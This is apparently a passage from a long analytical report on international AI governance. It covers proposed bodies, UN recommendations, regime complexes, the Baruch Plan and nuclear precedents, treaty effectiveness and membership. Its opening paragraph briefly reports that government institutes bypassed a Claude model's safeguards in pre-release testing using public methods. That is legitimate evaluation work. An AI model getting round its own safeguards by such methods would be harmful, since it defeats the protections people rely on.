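The American and British institutes' joint work outside the network's exercises provides better evidence on access. In late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let the two institutes test new models before release. The institutes got past the safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases using publicly known methods. Companies will evidently accept some outside testing, at least by friendly governments and on agreed terms. Ho and colleagues' concern about access still applies to deeper work on the weights, and to a laboratory whose members included rival states.

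In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. Britain's had replaced it with "Security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes its joint tests accurately, but it suggests a narrower task than the Safety Project's, which was meant to reduce dangers as well as measure them.

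### What joint research funds can buy

The Alignment Project comes closer to that task. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and 60 projects in eight countries had received the first grants. Members of the institutes' network and private foundations had earlier promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

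Grants avoid some of the difficulties of a central laboratory because researchers can stay where they are and the funder can back several competing ideas. But even if none of it went to salaries, £27 million (about $36 million) would buy only about 1,100 advanced chips at 2025 prices, far too few to train a frontier model.

Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations, or about $9 million an hour. The Alignment Project's entire budget would have covered four hours of that spending, and CERN's yearly budget about a week. Most of Microsoft's money goes on running products, so this is not a comparison of safety budgets, which companies rarely publish. Still, the gap suggests that even a Safety Project as large as CERN should study the companies' models rather than try to train rivals to them.

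## How later work regrouped the functions, and the case for many linked bodies

By late 2026 a UN panel, a network of national safety institutes, several standards bodies and a G7 reporting scheme were each doing part of the work that Ho and colleagues had divided among four institutions. No organisation was in charge of them all. Some researchers had expected this since early 2024, and some think it better than a central institution. The argument for this arrangement began with attempts to regroup the functions.

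### Seven models instead of four bodies

In September 2023, two months after the paper by Ho and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos sorted the proposals for new AI bodies by what each body would do. Their review, *International AI Institutions*, has seven models, and the paper's four bodies fit into five of them:

| Model | Body in the 2023 paper | Usual precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC |
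| Political consensus and norm-setting | None | G7, G20, climate conferences |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, FATF |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | IAEA |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN, ITER |
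| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the Global Fund |

The Governance Organization appears twice because Maas and Villalobos separate coordinating rules from enforcing them. That seems an improvement, since a state might accept common standards but refuse inspectors. But the sorting involves some judgement. Maas's slides for a 2024 talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list the Governance Organization only under enforcement, although Ho and colleagues had made monitoring optional. The Collaborative could also count as joint research if it built its own models.

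Political norm-setting is one of the two additions. A scientific panel can report that AI models are getting better at hacking, and engineers can write a test for it, but governments still have to agree that developers must pass the test, and on how much delay to accept. Governments negotiate similar questions about climate change at yearly conferences. None of the bodies that Ho and colleagues proposed had political norm-setting as its main job.

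Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals of this kind would use existing forums, such as the G20, and warn that broad forums often agree only on the minimum that every member can accept. For example, all G20 members support fairness in the group's AI principles, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU has moved to ban facial recognition on grounds of fairness, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity in the name of social stability.

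Emergency response, the other addition, partly fills the gap in the blackout example, where none of the paper's eight functions helped state C after the attack. It has precedents in other fields. The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency, and a 1986 convention requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. One proposal in the review, by Gutierrez, borrows Interpol's "red notices". A technical secretariat would issue them about dangerous AI systems, and developers could contest them before an arbitration board. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board, which might also block uploads of highly dangerous models.

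Maas and Villalobos doubt that international bodies could react fast enough once a dangerous system was in use. This is a good reason not to rely on emergency response alone, but a warning that comes too late for the first victim can still help others. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a duty to notify other governments could have led them to check their own systems weeks before the UN Scientific Panel published its brief.

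### What the UN's advisers recommended

Secretary-General Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government minister for digital affairs, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google.

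The members published an interim report eight weeks later. Like Ho and colleagues, they started from functions, and they listed seven. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) mentions regular assessments of AI, common standards, and cooperation on data, computing power and talent, all of which resemble functions in Ho and colleagues' paper. It also mentions coordinating emergency responses and developing binding accountability norms, which go further than that paper. The announcement described the list as tasks for "a potential institution", so a new agency still seemed possible.

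The final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contains seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel that would report every year
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, where governments could also choose to share information about serious AI incidents
- an exchange that would keep a register of AI standards and definitions
- a network of centres offering training, computing power and data
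- a global fund for countries that cannot pay for these themselves
- a framework for the use and exchange of training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

None of these bodies could inspect a data centre or punish anyone. After more than 40 meetings with governments and UN bodies and over 250 written submissions, the members concluded that the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They therefore looked for what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

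Those are two different reasons, because governments may be unwilling to pay for an agency that they need. The members seem to have recognised this, since they wrote that AI might one day require monitoring, enforcement and remedies for harm, as nuclear weapons had, if the risks became more acute. They did not specify in their summary how acute the risks would have to be, so it is hard to tell whether events such as the Hugging Face breach mean that an agency is now needed.

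Governments quickly acted on some of the advice. According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)*, the recommendations helped inspire the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted the same month. The UN Scientific Panel followed in 2025, along with a policy dialogue that meets once a year instead of twice.

### Why several bodies might work better than one

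Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. The regime complex for climate change includes a UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, development banks and a coalition of large cities. In March 2024, Carnegie Endowment researchers predicted that AI would have one too, and gave three reasons why it might suit the technology.

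First, the jobs require different expertise. People who know how to bring computing power to Malawi are unlikely to be experts on autonomous weapons. Second, each body can have the members it needs. The whole UN can discuss general principles, a few countries with advanced laboratories can compare safety tests, and companies can have seats where their knowledge is essential. Third, work can begin without a treaty, which takes years to negotiate and which the US Senate may never approve. For example, a loose group of governments produced the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in six months.

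Roberts and colleagues published a more sceptical argument two months later. They think two kinds of problem stand in the way of a powerful new institution. First, states distrust one another, especially over AI, because they expect it to bring military and economic advantages. Second, the institutions meant to overcome this distrust work badly. They have many more members than when they were founded, deal with more complicated problems and often overlap.

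Only a few places can build or regulate the most advanced AI, so an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. But Roberts and colleagues found little agreement among the three on what to do. In 2024 the EU favoured new laws, the United States preferred a lighter approach, and China combined industry self-discipline with targeted rules. Governments also disagreed about which risks mattered most, with Britain giving more weight to long-term dangers and the EU to existing harms such as bias.

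A central agency would also be slow to become useful. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it began to lead efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained its wider inspection powers in 1997. An AI agency that took 40 years to mature would be regulating technology its founders did not foresee. Its mandate might also be hard to change. Maas cites research showing that states usually design new organisations by copying old ones, which saves effort but can give a new problem an unsuitable institution.

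Existing bodies know their own fields. The IAEA has started work on AI in nuclear power, and the World Health Organization on AI in medicine. A new agency would have to duplicate their expertise or persuade them to give up part of their work. The Carnegie Endowment researchers would rather build AI expertise in every such body, because AI, like electricity, affects almost everything.

Finally, a central body could be weak if it needs every government's agreement, because its rules may be too vague to matter. A body with real powers could fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, which have strong reasons to shape those powers. Roberts and colleagues think an IAEA for AI would be more vulnerable to company influence than the IAEA itself, because large technology companies have so much money at stake. Having many bodies does not remove this danger. The campaign group Access Now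 left the Partnership on AI, an organisation founded by technology companies and others, in 2020 because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

These arguments are strongest against a single all-purpose agency, which Ho and colleagues never proposed. Roberts and colleagues consider an arrangement much like the one Ho and colleagues described, with a handful of new bodies for particular tasks. They call it more realistic than an all-purpose agency, but fear that it would fragment the field further and that governments would struggle to create several institutions at once. They would add new bodies only after improving the existing ones. Since Ho and colleagues left open whether existing organisations could take on the work, the two groups disagree mainly about what to try first.

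Roberts and colleagues take encouragement from climate policy. After governments failed to reach a strong agreement in Copenhagen in 2009, the focus moved to action by countries, cities and companies, with the IPCC supplying common evidence. This kept cooperation going after central negotiations had stalled. But it has not yet solved climate change, and there may be less time for gradual progress on AI.

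### Gaps, duplication and the laxest forum

In a regime complex, no one is responsible for identifying gaps. The Carnegie Endowment researchers acknowledge that some problems can therefore go unaddressed while several bodies work on others, and that governments become harder to hold accountable.

AI standards show the duplication. The number published by three groups of standards bodies rose from three in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, according to the United Nations report, yet basic terms such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definitions. Companies can choose among the standards, which is known as forum shopping. Companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration of November 2026 alongside governments. A developer could sign it too, obtain an ISO certificate for its management and answer the OECD's questions about the G7 code. It would then have three respectable endorsements,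 although none of the schemes would necessarily have required an outsider to test its latest model.

States can do the same. In the blackout example, A could join a group that asked only for voluntary reports and tell C that it was already cooperating internationally. C could set up a stricter group, but A would not have to join. Rival powers may even create competing institutions. In 2024 Roberts and colleagues already saw signs of two separate systems, because China did not belong to the Global Partnership on AI and no Chinese company belonged to the Partnership on AI.

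Small countries and charities cannot afford to attend every forum. The UN's advisers looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 48 of Africa's 54 countries had joined none. In theory, having many forums gives more people a chance to take part, but it favours governments that can send a delegation to each.

The first arrangement may also be hard to change. Maas recalls that the American diplomat George Kennan proposed an international environmental agency in 1970. Governments did not create one with the authority he proposed, and environmental law is still split among many treaties. This history is a reason to consider structure carefully from the start, but it doesn't prove that Kennan's agency would have done better.

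Maas notes that states can choose a different forum to advance policy as well as to stall it. Canada and its partners negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked it. More than 160 countries have joined the treaty at some point, but not the United States, China or Russia, three of the most important military powers.

The harm done by scattered bodies therefore depends on their function. Two funds that both pay for computing power in Africa may waste some money on administration, but researchers still get more computers. Two laboratories that study the same safety problem can check each other's results. Two licensing systems are much more dangerous if a developer can choose the easier one. The case for linked bodies is good for research, advice and access, but weakest for rules that someone has an incentive to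 avoid.

Better coordination would help with some of these problems. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the G20 ask the OECD for expert guidance on AI policy, as it has done on international tax. Bodies could also share information, agree on who does what and settle conflicts between their rules. The Carnegie Endowment researchers want countries to agree on common principles at the start. But better information will not stop a government from deliberately picking the weakest rules.

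That requires other countries to attach consequences to the choice. The Financial Action Task Force began as a small G7 project, but its lists carry weight partly because the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have accepted its standards. A small group concerned with AI could gain similar influence without becoming a world agency. Trager and colleagues' trade bans would provide the consequences. The Carnegie researchers warn that rival groups, such as the BRICS countries, could copy the method and divide the world economy further.

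### How much influence the 2023 paper had

The clearest evidence of the paper's influence is that other researchers used it directly. Maas and Villalobos included all four of its bodies in their review, and drew on the doubts of Ho and colleagues when they criticised four of the seven models. Maas used several of the proposals again in his 2024 talk. The Carnegie Endowment researchers cited Ho's announcement of the paper three times, once as one of the sources they condensed into four functions: scientific understanding, standards, access and collective security.

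The first three of those closely match the Commission, the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. The fourth covers weapons, arms races and crises, which the paper discussed less. The AI Safety Project has no equivalent. The Carnegie researchers thought a joint laboratory would be expensive, and wanted someone to find out first whether existing research left gaps for it to fill.

A citation can also be weak evidence of influence. Roberts and colleagues cite the paper in their first footnote, but only as a source on AI's risks. They do not discuss the four bodies it proposes, even though their argument bears directly on them. Researchers' use of the paper also does not show that any government changed its plans.

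Some ideas reappeared in their authors' later work. Trager, Carnegie and Ho helped to write the proposal for the International AI Organization, which turned the Governance Organization's loose outline into a detailed plan. Only a month separated the two papers, so they probably came from the same research effort, rather than the first influencing the second. Trager later worked on which AI policies need international agreement and how to verify them. Bengio may have brought ideas about scientific advice to the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel, but Britain and the UN had good reasons to choose him regardless of the paper.

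Many other similarities may be coincidence. Calls for an AI version of the IPCC dated back to 2018. Announcing the paper in July, Ho (2023) wrote that many discussions had already drawn on ICAO, CERN and the IAEA. The UN's advisers, who cited the IPCC as a precedent for their panel, could have got the idea from many sources other than the paper.

The UN advisers' global fund is a slightly better candidate. They wanted it to draw on the experience of Gavi and the Global Fund, both of which Ho and colleagues had used as precedents for the Collaborative. But anyone designing a fund for poorer countries would probably think of those two first. A more unusual idea, such as an international laboratory that studies the safety of other people's models and does not build its own, would be stronger evidence, but the advisers recommended nothing like it.

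The paper gave researchers a useful set of categories, but little evidence shows that it caused governments to create any of the bodies that now exist. A draft resolution or an official's account of the negotiations could change that judgement. The resemblance between those bodies and the paper's proposals is not enough to show influence, because so many people were making the same comparisons in 2023.

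### Did company employees shape the options?

Roberts and colleagues accuse large technology companies of drawing attention away from the harms their products already cause and towards more speculative ones. They think the companies succeeded in framing Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit this way. They do not direct the charge at the 2023 paper, but it is fair to ask whether it applies, because five of the paper's authors worked for, or under contract to, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

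The accusation has only limited support in the text. Ho and colleagues emphasise future dangers, but two of their four objectives, spreading technology and harmonising regulation, would matter even if AI were harmless. They also discuss licences and inspections that could cost Google DeepMind and OpenAI money.

However, strict rules may still serve a large company's interests. If a licence cost $10 million a year, Google could easily afford it, but a small competitor might have to close. Maas and Villalobos report a related objection from Howard, who thinks central control over the most advanced AI would mainly benefit the companies that already lead. The paper's discussion of licences therefore doesn't settle the matter.

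The bodies' proposed terms with companies are more revealing. The Safety Project would depend on developers agreeing to provide their models, and the Collaborative might pay developers for access. Three months earlier, Chowdhury had proposed a body that could give companies binding orders. The Governance Organization in the paper she then co-wrote would mainly set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Company influence would produce this kind of difference, but the difference doesn't prove such influence, because eleven authors have to compromise and governments might have rejected her version anyway.

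The Carnegie Endowment researchers worked for a think tank and thanked charitable foundations for their funding, yet three of their four functions match the paper's. That suggests the basic list of functions did not depend on who employed its authors, although the Carnegie researchers had drawn partly on the paper's list. The UN's interim list added binding accountability, which companies might well have preferred to leave out, and a Google executive co-chaired that work.

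## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Most proposals for an international AI body cite an older institution as a model. The argument usually has three steps: an institution worked for another technology, AI resembles that technology in the relevant respects, and so a similar institution could work for AI. Either premise can be wrong. Flying might have become safer without ICAO, for example, and AI may lack whatever made airlines easy to regulate.

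Supporters of the proposals know the precedents are imperfect. When announcing the 2023 paper, Ho warned that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, though the paper draws precedents from all three. The Carnegie Endowment researchers complained in 2024 that people listed such models but seldom examined how relevant they were.

### AI and five precedents

The table below compares AI with five common precedents on features that helped those institutions work. The entries are rough judgements. The last column gives the precedent closest to AI on each feature.

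| Feature | IPCC | ICAO | IAEA | Gavi | CERN | AI in 2026 | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled science | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but proven methods | No | CERN |
| Countable input | Tonnes of emissions | Aircraft | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Doses | None needed | Chips, but not copied models | IAEA |
| Few actors | No | Few aircraft makers, many airlines | Few countries enrich uranium | Few vaccine makers | 12 founding states | Few leading developers, very many users | ICAO |
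| Ownership | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly state at first | Mostly private makers | Public | Mostly private | Gavi |
| Pace of change | Decades | Years to decades | Decades | Years | Decades per machine | Months | None |
| Military value | Low | Low for airliners | Very high | Low | None intended | High | IAEA |
| Loss from staying out | A say in the findings | Possibly air routes | Help with nuclear energy | Cheaper vaccines | A vote on its council | Very little | IPCC |

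No precedent is the closest match to AI on more than two features, and none comes close to matching its pace. But counting matches would be misleading, because different features matter for each institution's job. A laboratory doesn't need settled science, since physicists built CERN to answer open questions. A scientific panel needs a body of research to assess, so the IPCC is a weaker guide for AI than its popularity suggests. A body that distributes general-purpose AI would have to consider the military value of its models, a problem Gavi doesn't face with pneumonia vaccines.

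Like the nuclear technology that the IAEA inspects, AI has a countable input and military value. Both features matter a great deal to inspectors, but the match is only partial. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Sastry and co-authors, favours controlling chips much as governments control uranium, but concedes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. It also finds no nuclear counterpart to publishing a trained model's weights, after which controls on chips may achieve little. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the consequences of AI and nuclear technology, not their physics, and treats AI's much faster spread as the main difference.

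Governments could change the situation described in the last row of the table. Ho and colleagues point out that most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain is in a small number of countries. If those countries sold chips and cloud computing only to states that joined an AI organisation, staying out would put a state at a disadvantage, as it can in aviation. ICAO would then be a much better precedent than it is now.

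### The plan for an Atomic Development Authority

The best-known failure among the precedents is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. The plan centred on an Atomic Development Authority, which governments never created. Ho and colleagues cite it as a model for their Frontier AI Collaborative.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. (Dafoe later co-wrote the 2023 paper.) In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before an arms race began. His meeting with Roosevelt mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr left thinking he had made an impact.

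The idea became respectable after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the American Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out what the United States should propose there. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. The State Department published their plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

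The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could stop countries from misusing their own atomic industries. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would:

- own and run all the world's mining, refining and production of material for bombs
- have a monopoly on dangerous work, including research on weapons
- supply countries with fuel for power plants, which it would license and inspect
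- spread its own plants among many countries, so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

A monopoly would make violations easier to recognise. Any national uranium refinery would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what a country meant to do with it. The proposal for MAGIC, an AI laboratory, relies on the same idea, since every large training run outside it would be illegal.

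The plan had serious weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing", mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium so that the fuel would work in a power plant but not in a bomb. The consultants admitted that this was not foolproof, other scientists soon criticised it, and it turned out not to work. The consultants also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

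### The Baruch Plan

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Zaidi and Dafoe describe three important changes in his version. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

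On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan, so that countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained the Soviet position with a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards, he said, were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing, while the United States still had its bombs.

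On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report that included Baruch's ban on vetoes, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

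### Why the talks collapsed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs, since the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and the Soviet army was much larger. They also underestimated the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the industry and the good uranium to catch up soon.

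Inspection was the hardest problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Baruch instead spent much of his effort on the veto, although Acheson and others thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it with or without a vote.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans for future technologies can become official policy when an invention is spectacular and normal politics seems to have failed, but they warn that this support can be shallow. Baruch's team backed international control only as long as the United States gave up nothing important, and dropped it when the Soviet Union refused. The failure made violent alternatives more respectable. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand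 Russell, a pacifist, called for threatening war.

These lessons may not all apply to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe list some differences that make international control harder. Private companies lead AI development, and its dangers are harder to picture than a city destroyed by a nuclear bomb. A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests, which would make control easier.

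The episode is also only one case, and a single large shock might have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning from the many decisions along the way and giving less weight to the outcome. The dispute over who should reveal what first is probably the most useful part for AI, because any agreement to inspect data centres will have to settle the same question.

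### The institutions that did not survive

In the summary of their paper, Ho and colleagues name twelve models for the four bodies they propose. All of them exist today except the Atomic Development Authority. The paper also mentions the failure to agree on inspections for biological weapons, but as a warning rather than a model.

Looking mainly at institutions that survived can make a common feature look like a cause of success. Suppose governments tried to create 45 technical agencies with a scientific staff and five without, and that nine of the 45 survived and one of the five. The survival rate is one in five either way, so the scientific staff made no difference. But someone who studied only the ten survivors would find that nine had a scientific staff, and might conclude that an AI agency needs one too.

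The institutions that exist today may also be weaker versions of what was first proposed. The Atomic Development Authority in Baruch's speech would have owned dangerous nuclear sites itself, whereas the IAEA, founded eleven years later, inspects sites that states own. Between 1920 and 1945 people also proposed putting aviation under international control, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the next best comparison after atomic energy. Governments settled for ICAO, which cannot ground an airline. So the record gives some support to an AI body with limited powers, but very little to one that would own the technology.

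### How often treaties achieve their aims

Individual cases cannot show how often international agreements succeed. Steven Hoffman and co-authors tried to measure this in a 2022 study that took ten years. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman explains that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only 82 of those gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

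The researchers converted each result to a common scale so that they could compare results on child labour with, for example, those on trade. Their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out many of their comparisons in advance, including those by policy area, enforcement and number of countries. That makes it less likely that they searched the data for striking patterns afterwards.

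Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the results:

- Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.
- Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not.
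- Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better. Those from economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not.
- Effects looked larger when researchers measured them at signing than after the treaty became law.

This is discouraging for most existing AI schemes. The G7's reporting framework depends on transparency, and neither it nor the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security has any sanctions. The results are more encouraging for the trade penalties in the proposed International AI Organization. But a treaty that reduces tariffs benefits each country directly, and each quickly notices if the other side breaks it. An AI safety treaty that used tariffs as a punishment would lack those advantages, so its best support comes from the finding on enforcement.

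The study also has important limits. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and these are the ones whose effects researchers found possible to measure. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members for other reasons. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, which could explain the association even if the convention did not cause child labour. A security treaty may also prevent a rare disaster without producing much that can be measured. The lack of a measurable effect is therefore a good reason to doubt a new treaty without penalties, but weak evidence that every existing one is useless.

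### How five security agreements were broken

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues examined five security agreements with AI in mind and looked for breaches of each.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its scale from defectors, the first of them in 1989, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Iran was subject to IAEA inspections, but an Iranian opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed the violations afterwards. Both cases strengthen the argument for protecting whistleblowers in any AI agreement.

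Other agreements failed after everyone knew about the problem. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. It also shielded Syria in the Security Council after Syria used chemical weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, so Russia could block updates to the control lists and the other members could not expel it.

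Successful inspections may not be enough to save an agreement. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to break the limits.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification is essential, while Hoffman finds that oversight did not help. They could both be right if inspection works only when penalties follow. If an AI agency relied on governments to punish violations, as the IAEA does, violations by powerful states could still go unpunished even if excellent inspectors documented them.

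Wasil and colleagues also report some features that AI negotiators could copy. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election, taking geography into account. It also helps members use nuclear energy peacefully, which gives countries a reason to join. But because the study focuses on breaches, it cannot show how many violations the five agreements prevented.

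### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Critics have attacked the nuclear comparison more than any other. Hatz collects their objections. Kaushik, among others, argues that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that software is hard to detect, and Sepasspour argues that AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Several writers point out that Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the nuclear danger, and that they have no shared understanding of the danger from AI.

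Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. Concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, help people describe exactly how AI differs. That history also contains warnings. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a similar plan for AI will probably look unfair to whichever country is behind. Officials may also be more willing to discuss bold ideas for AI because serious people once proposed something equally bold, handing atomic energy to an international body.

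This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support the argument that an IAEA for AI would work, which depends on real similarities between nuclear technology and AI. Hatz counts the discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a valuable lesson. I agree, but by that standard almost any comparison is useful.

The more important disagreement is about which moment in nuclear history resembles the present. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* accepts that the Baruch Plan failed because countries would not give up sovereignty, but points to the SALT agreements as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. But the first SALT agreements were signed in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had enormous arsenals. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and co-authors think the Non-Proliferation Treaty also became possible only once the superpowers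 could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If AI follows the same path, rivals may not reach an agreement until after the race it was meant to prevent.

### What would make a precedent informative

A precedent is useful only if it comes with a testable explanation of why the institution worked. For example, if states obey ICAO because they fear losing flights, countries with a lot of foreign air traffic should fix their problems faster after a public warning than countries with little. Thailand took ten years to regain its American rating despite its tourist industry, which counts slightly against this explanation. A proper test would compare every country that received a warning, including those that never recovered. If countries with more foreign air traffic were no faster, ICAO would still be evidence that states accept audits, but it would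 no longer support using trade bans to enforce AI rules.

Researchers could learn more from the IAEA's record by listing every known secret nuclear programme and noting who discovered it, how long that took and what happened next. If defectors and spies found most of them, an AI agency should probably spend less on counting declared chips and more on finding undeclared ones.

All the precedents are weakest on speed, but researchers could still compare them by measuring how long each body took to change its rules after the technology changed. Wasil and colleagues found that New START struggled to keep up with hypersonic missiles, and the Biological Weapons Convention with synthetic biology, though both technologies moved more slowly than AI does.

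Precedents from other fields are becoming less necessary for some functions. The International AI Safety Report is direct evidence that experts can assess AI within months, which the IPCC's record could not establish. Governments have no comparable experience of inspecting one another's data centres or banning trade in uncertified AI. Those proposals depend most on precedent, and their precedents are the least reassuring.

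## Whether the leading AI states would take part

Inspections and trade bans would also need the right countries to take part. Supporters of international rules disagree about which countries should join first. Some would start with a small group, either of like-minded countries or of those that lead in AI, and let more join later. Others want every country to take part from the start.

### A small group or every country

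Ho and colleagues write that aligned countries can make decisions more easily if they form a "governance club", but may struggle to enlist other countries. The rules may also need to apply everywhere, particularly in countries whose companies lead in AI. Ho and colleagues do not choose between a club and broader membership, and consider it unclear what process would be both legitimate and effective.

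A simple calculation shows why small groups reach agreement faster. Suppose each country is 99% likely to accept a draft treaty, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them accept it is 95% for five countries but only 14% for the 193 members of the UN. These figures exaggerate the difficulty of getting a large group to agree, because real governments influence one another and some forums decide by majority vote. But they help explain why negotiators in large forums keep weakening a text until the most reluctant government will accept it.

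Past agreements show that it can be hard to bring in states that did not join at the start. China applied in 1986 to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries had created in 1947, but it did not join its successor, the WTO, until 2001. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because only five members may keep nuclear weapons. The Financial Action Task Force has had more success, and Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt its standards without being full members because they see a benefit.

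Whether latecomers join an institution probably depends on what its founders ask of them. The Financial Action Task Force asks countries to adopt rules against money laundering, which help their banks do business abroad. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would require India to give up its nuclear weapons. A small group of AI states could perhaps spread a testing standard as the Task Force spread its rules, but it would have much more trouble getting other states to accept a rule that preserved the group's lead.

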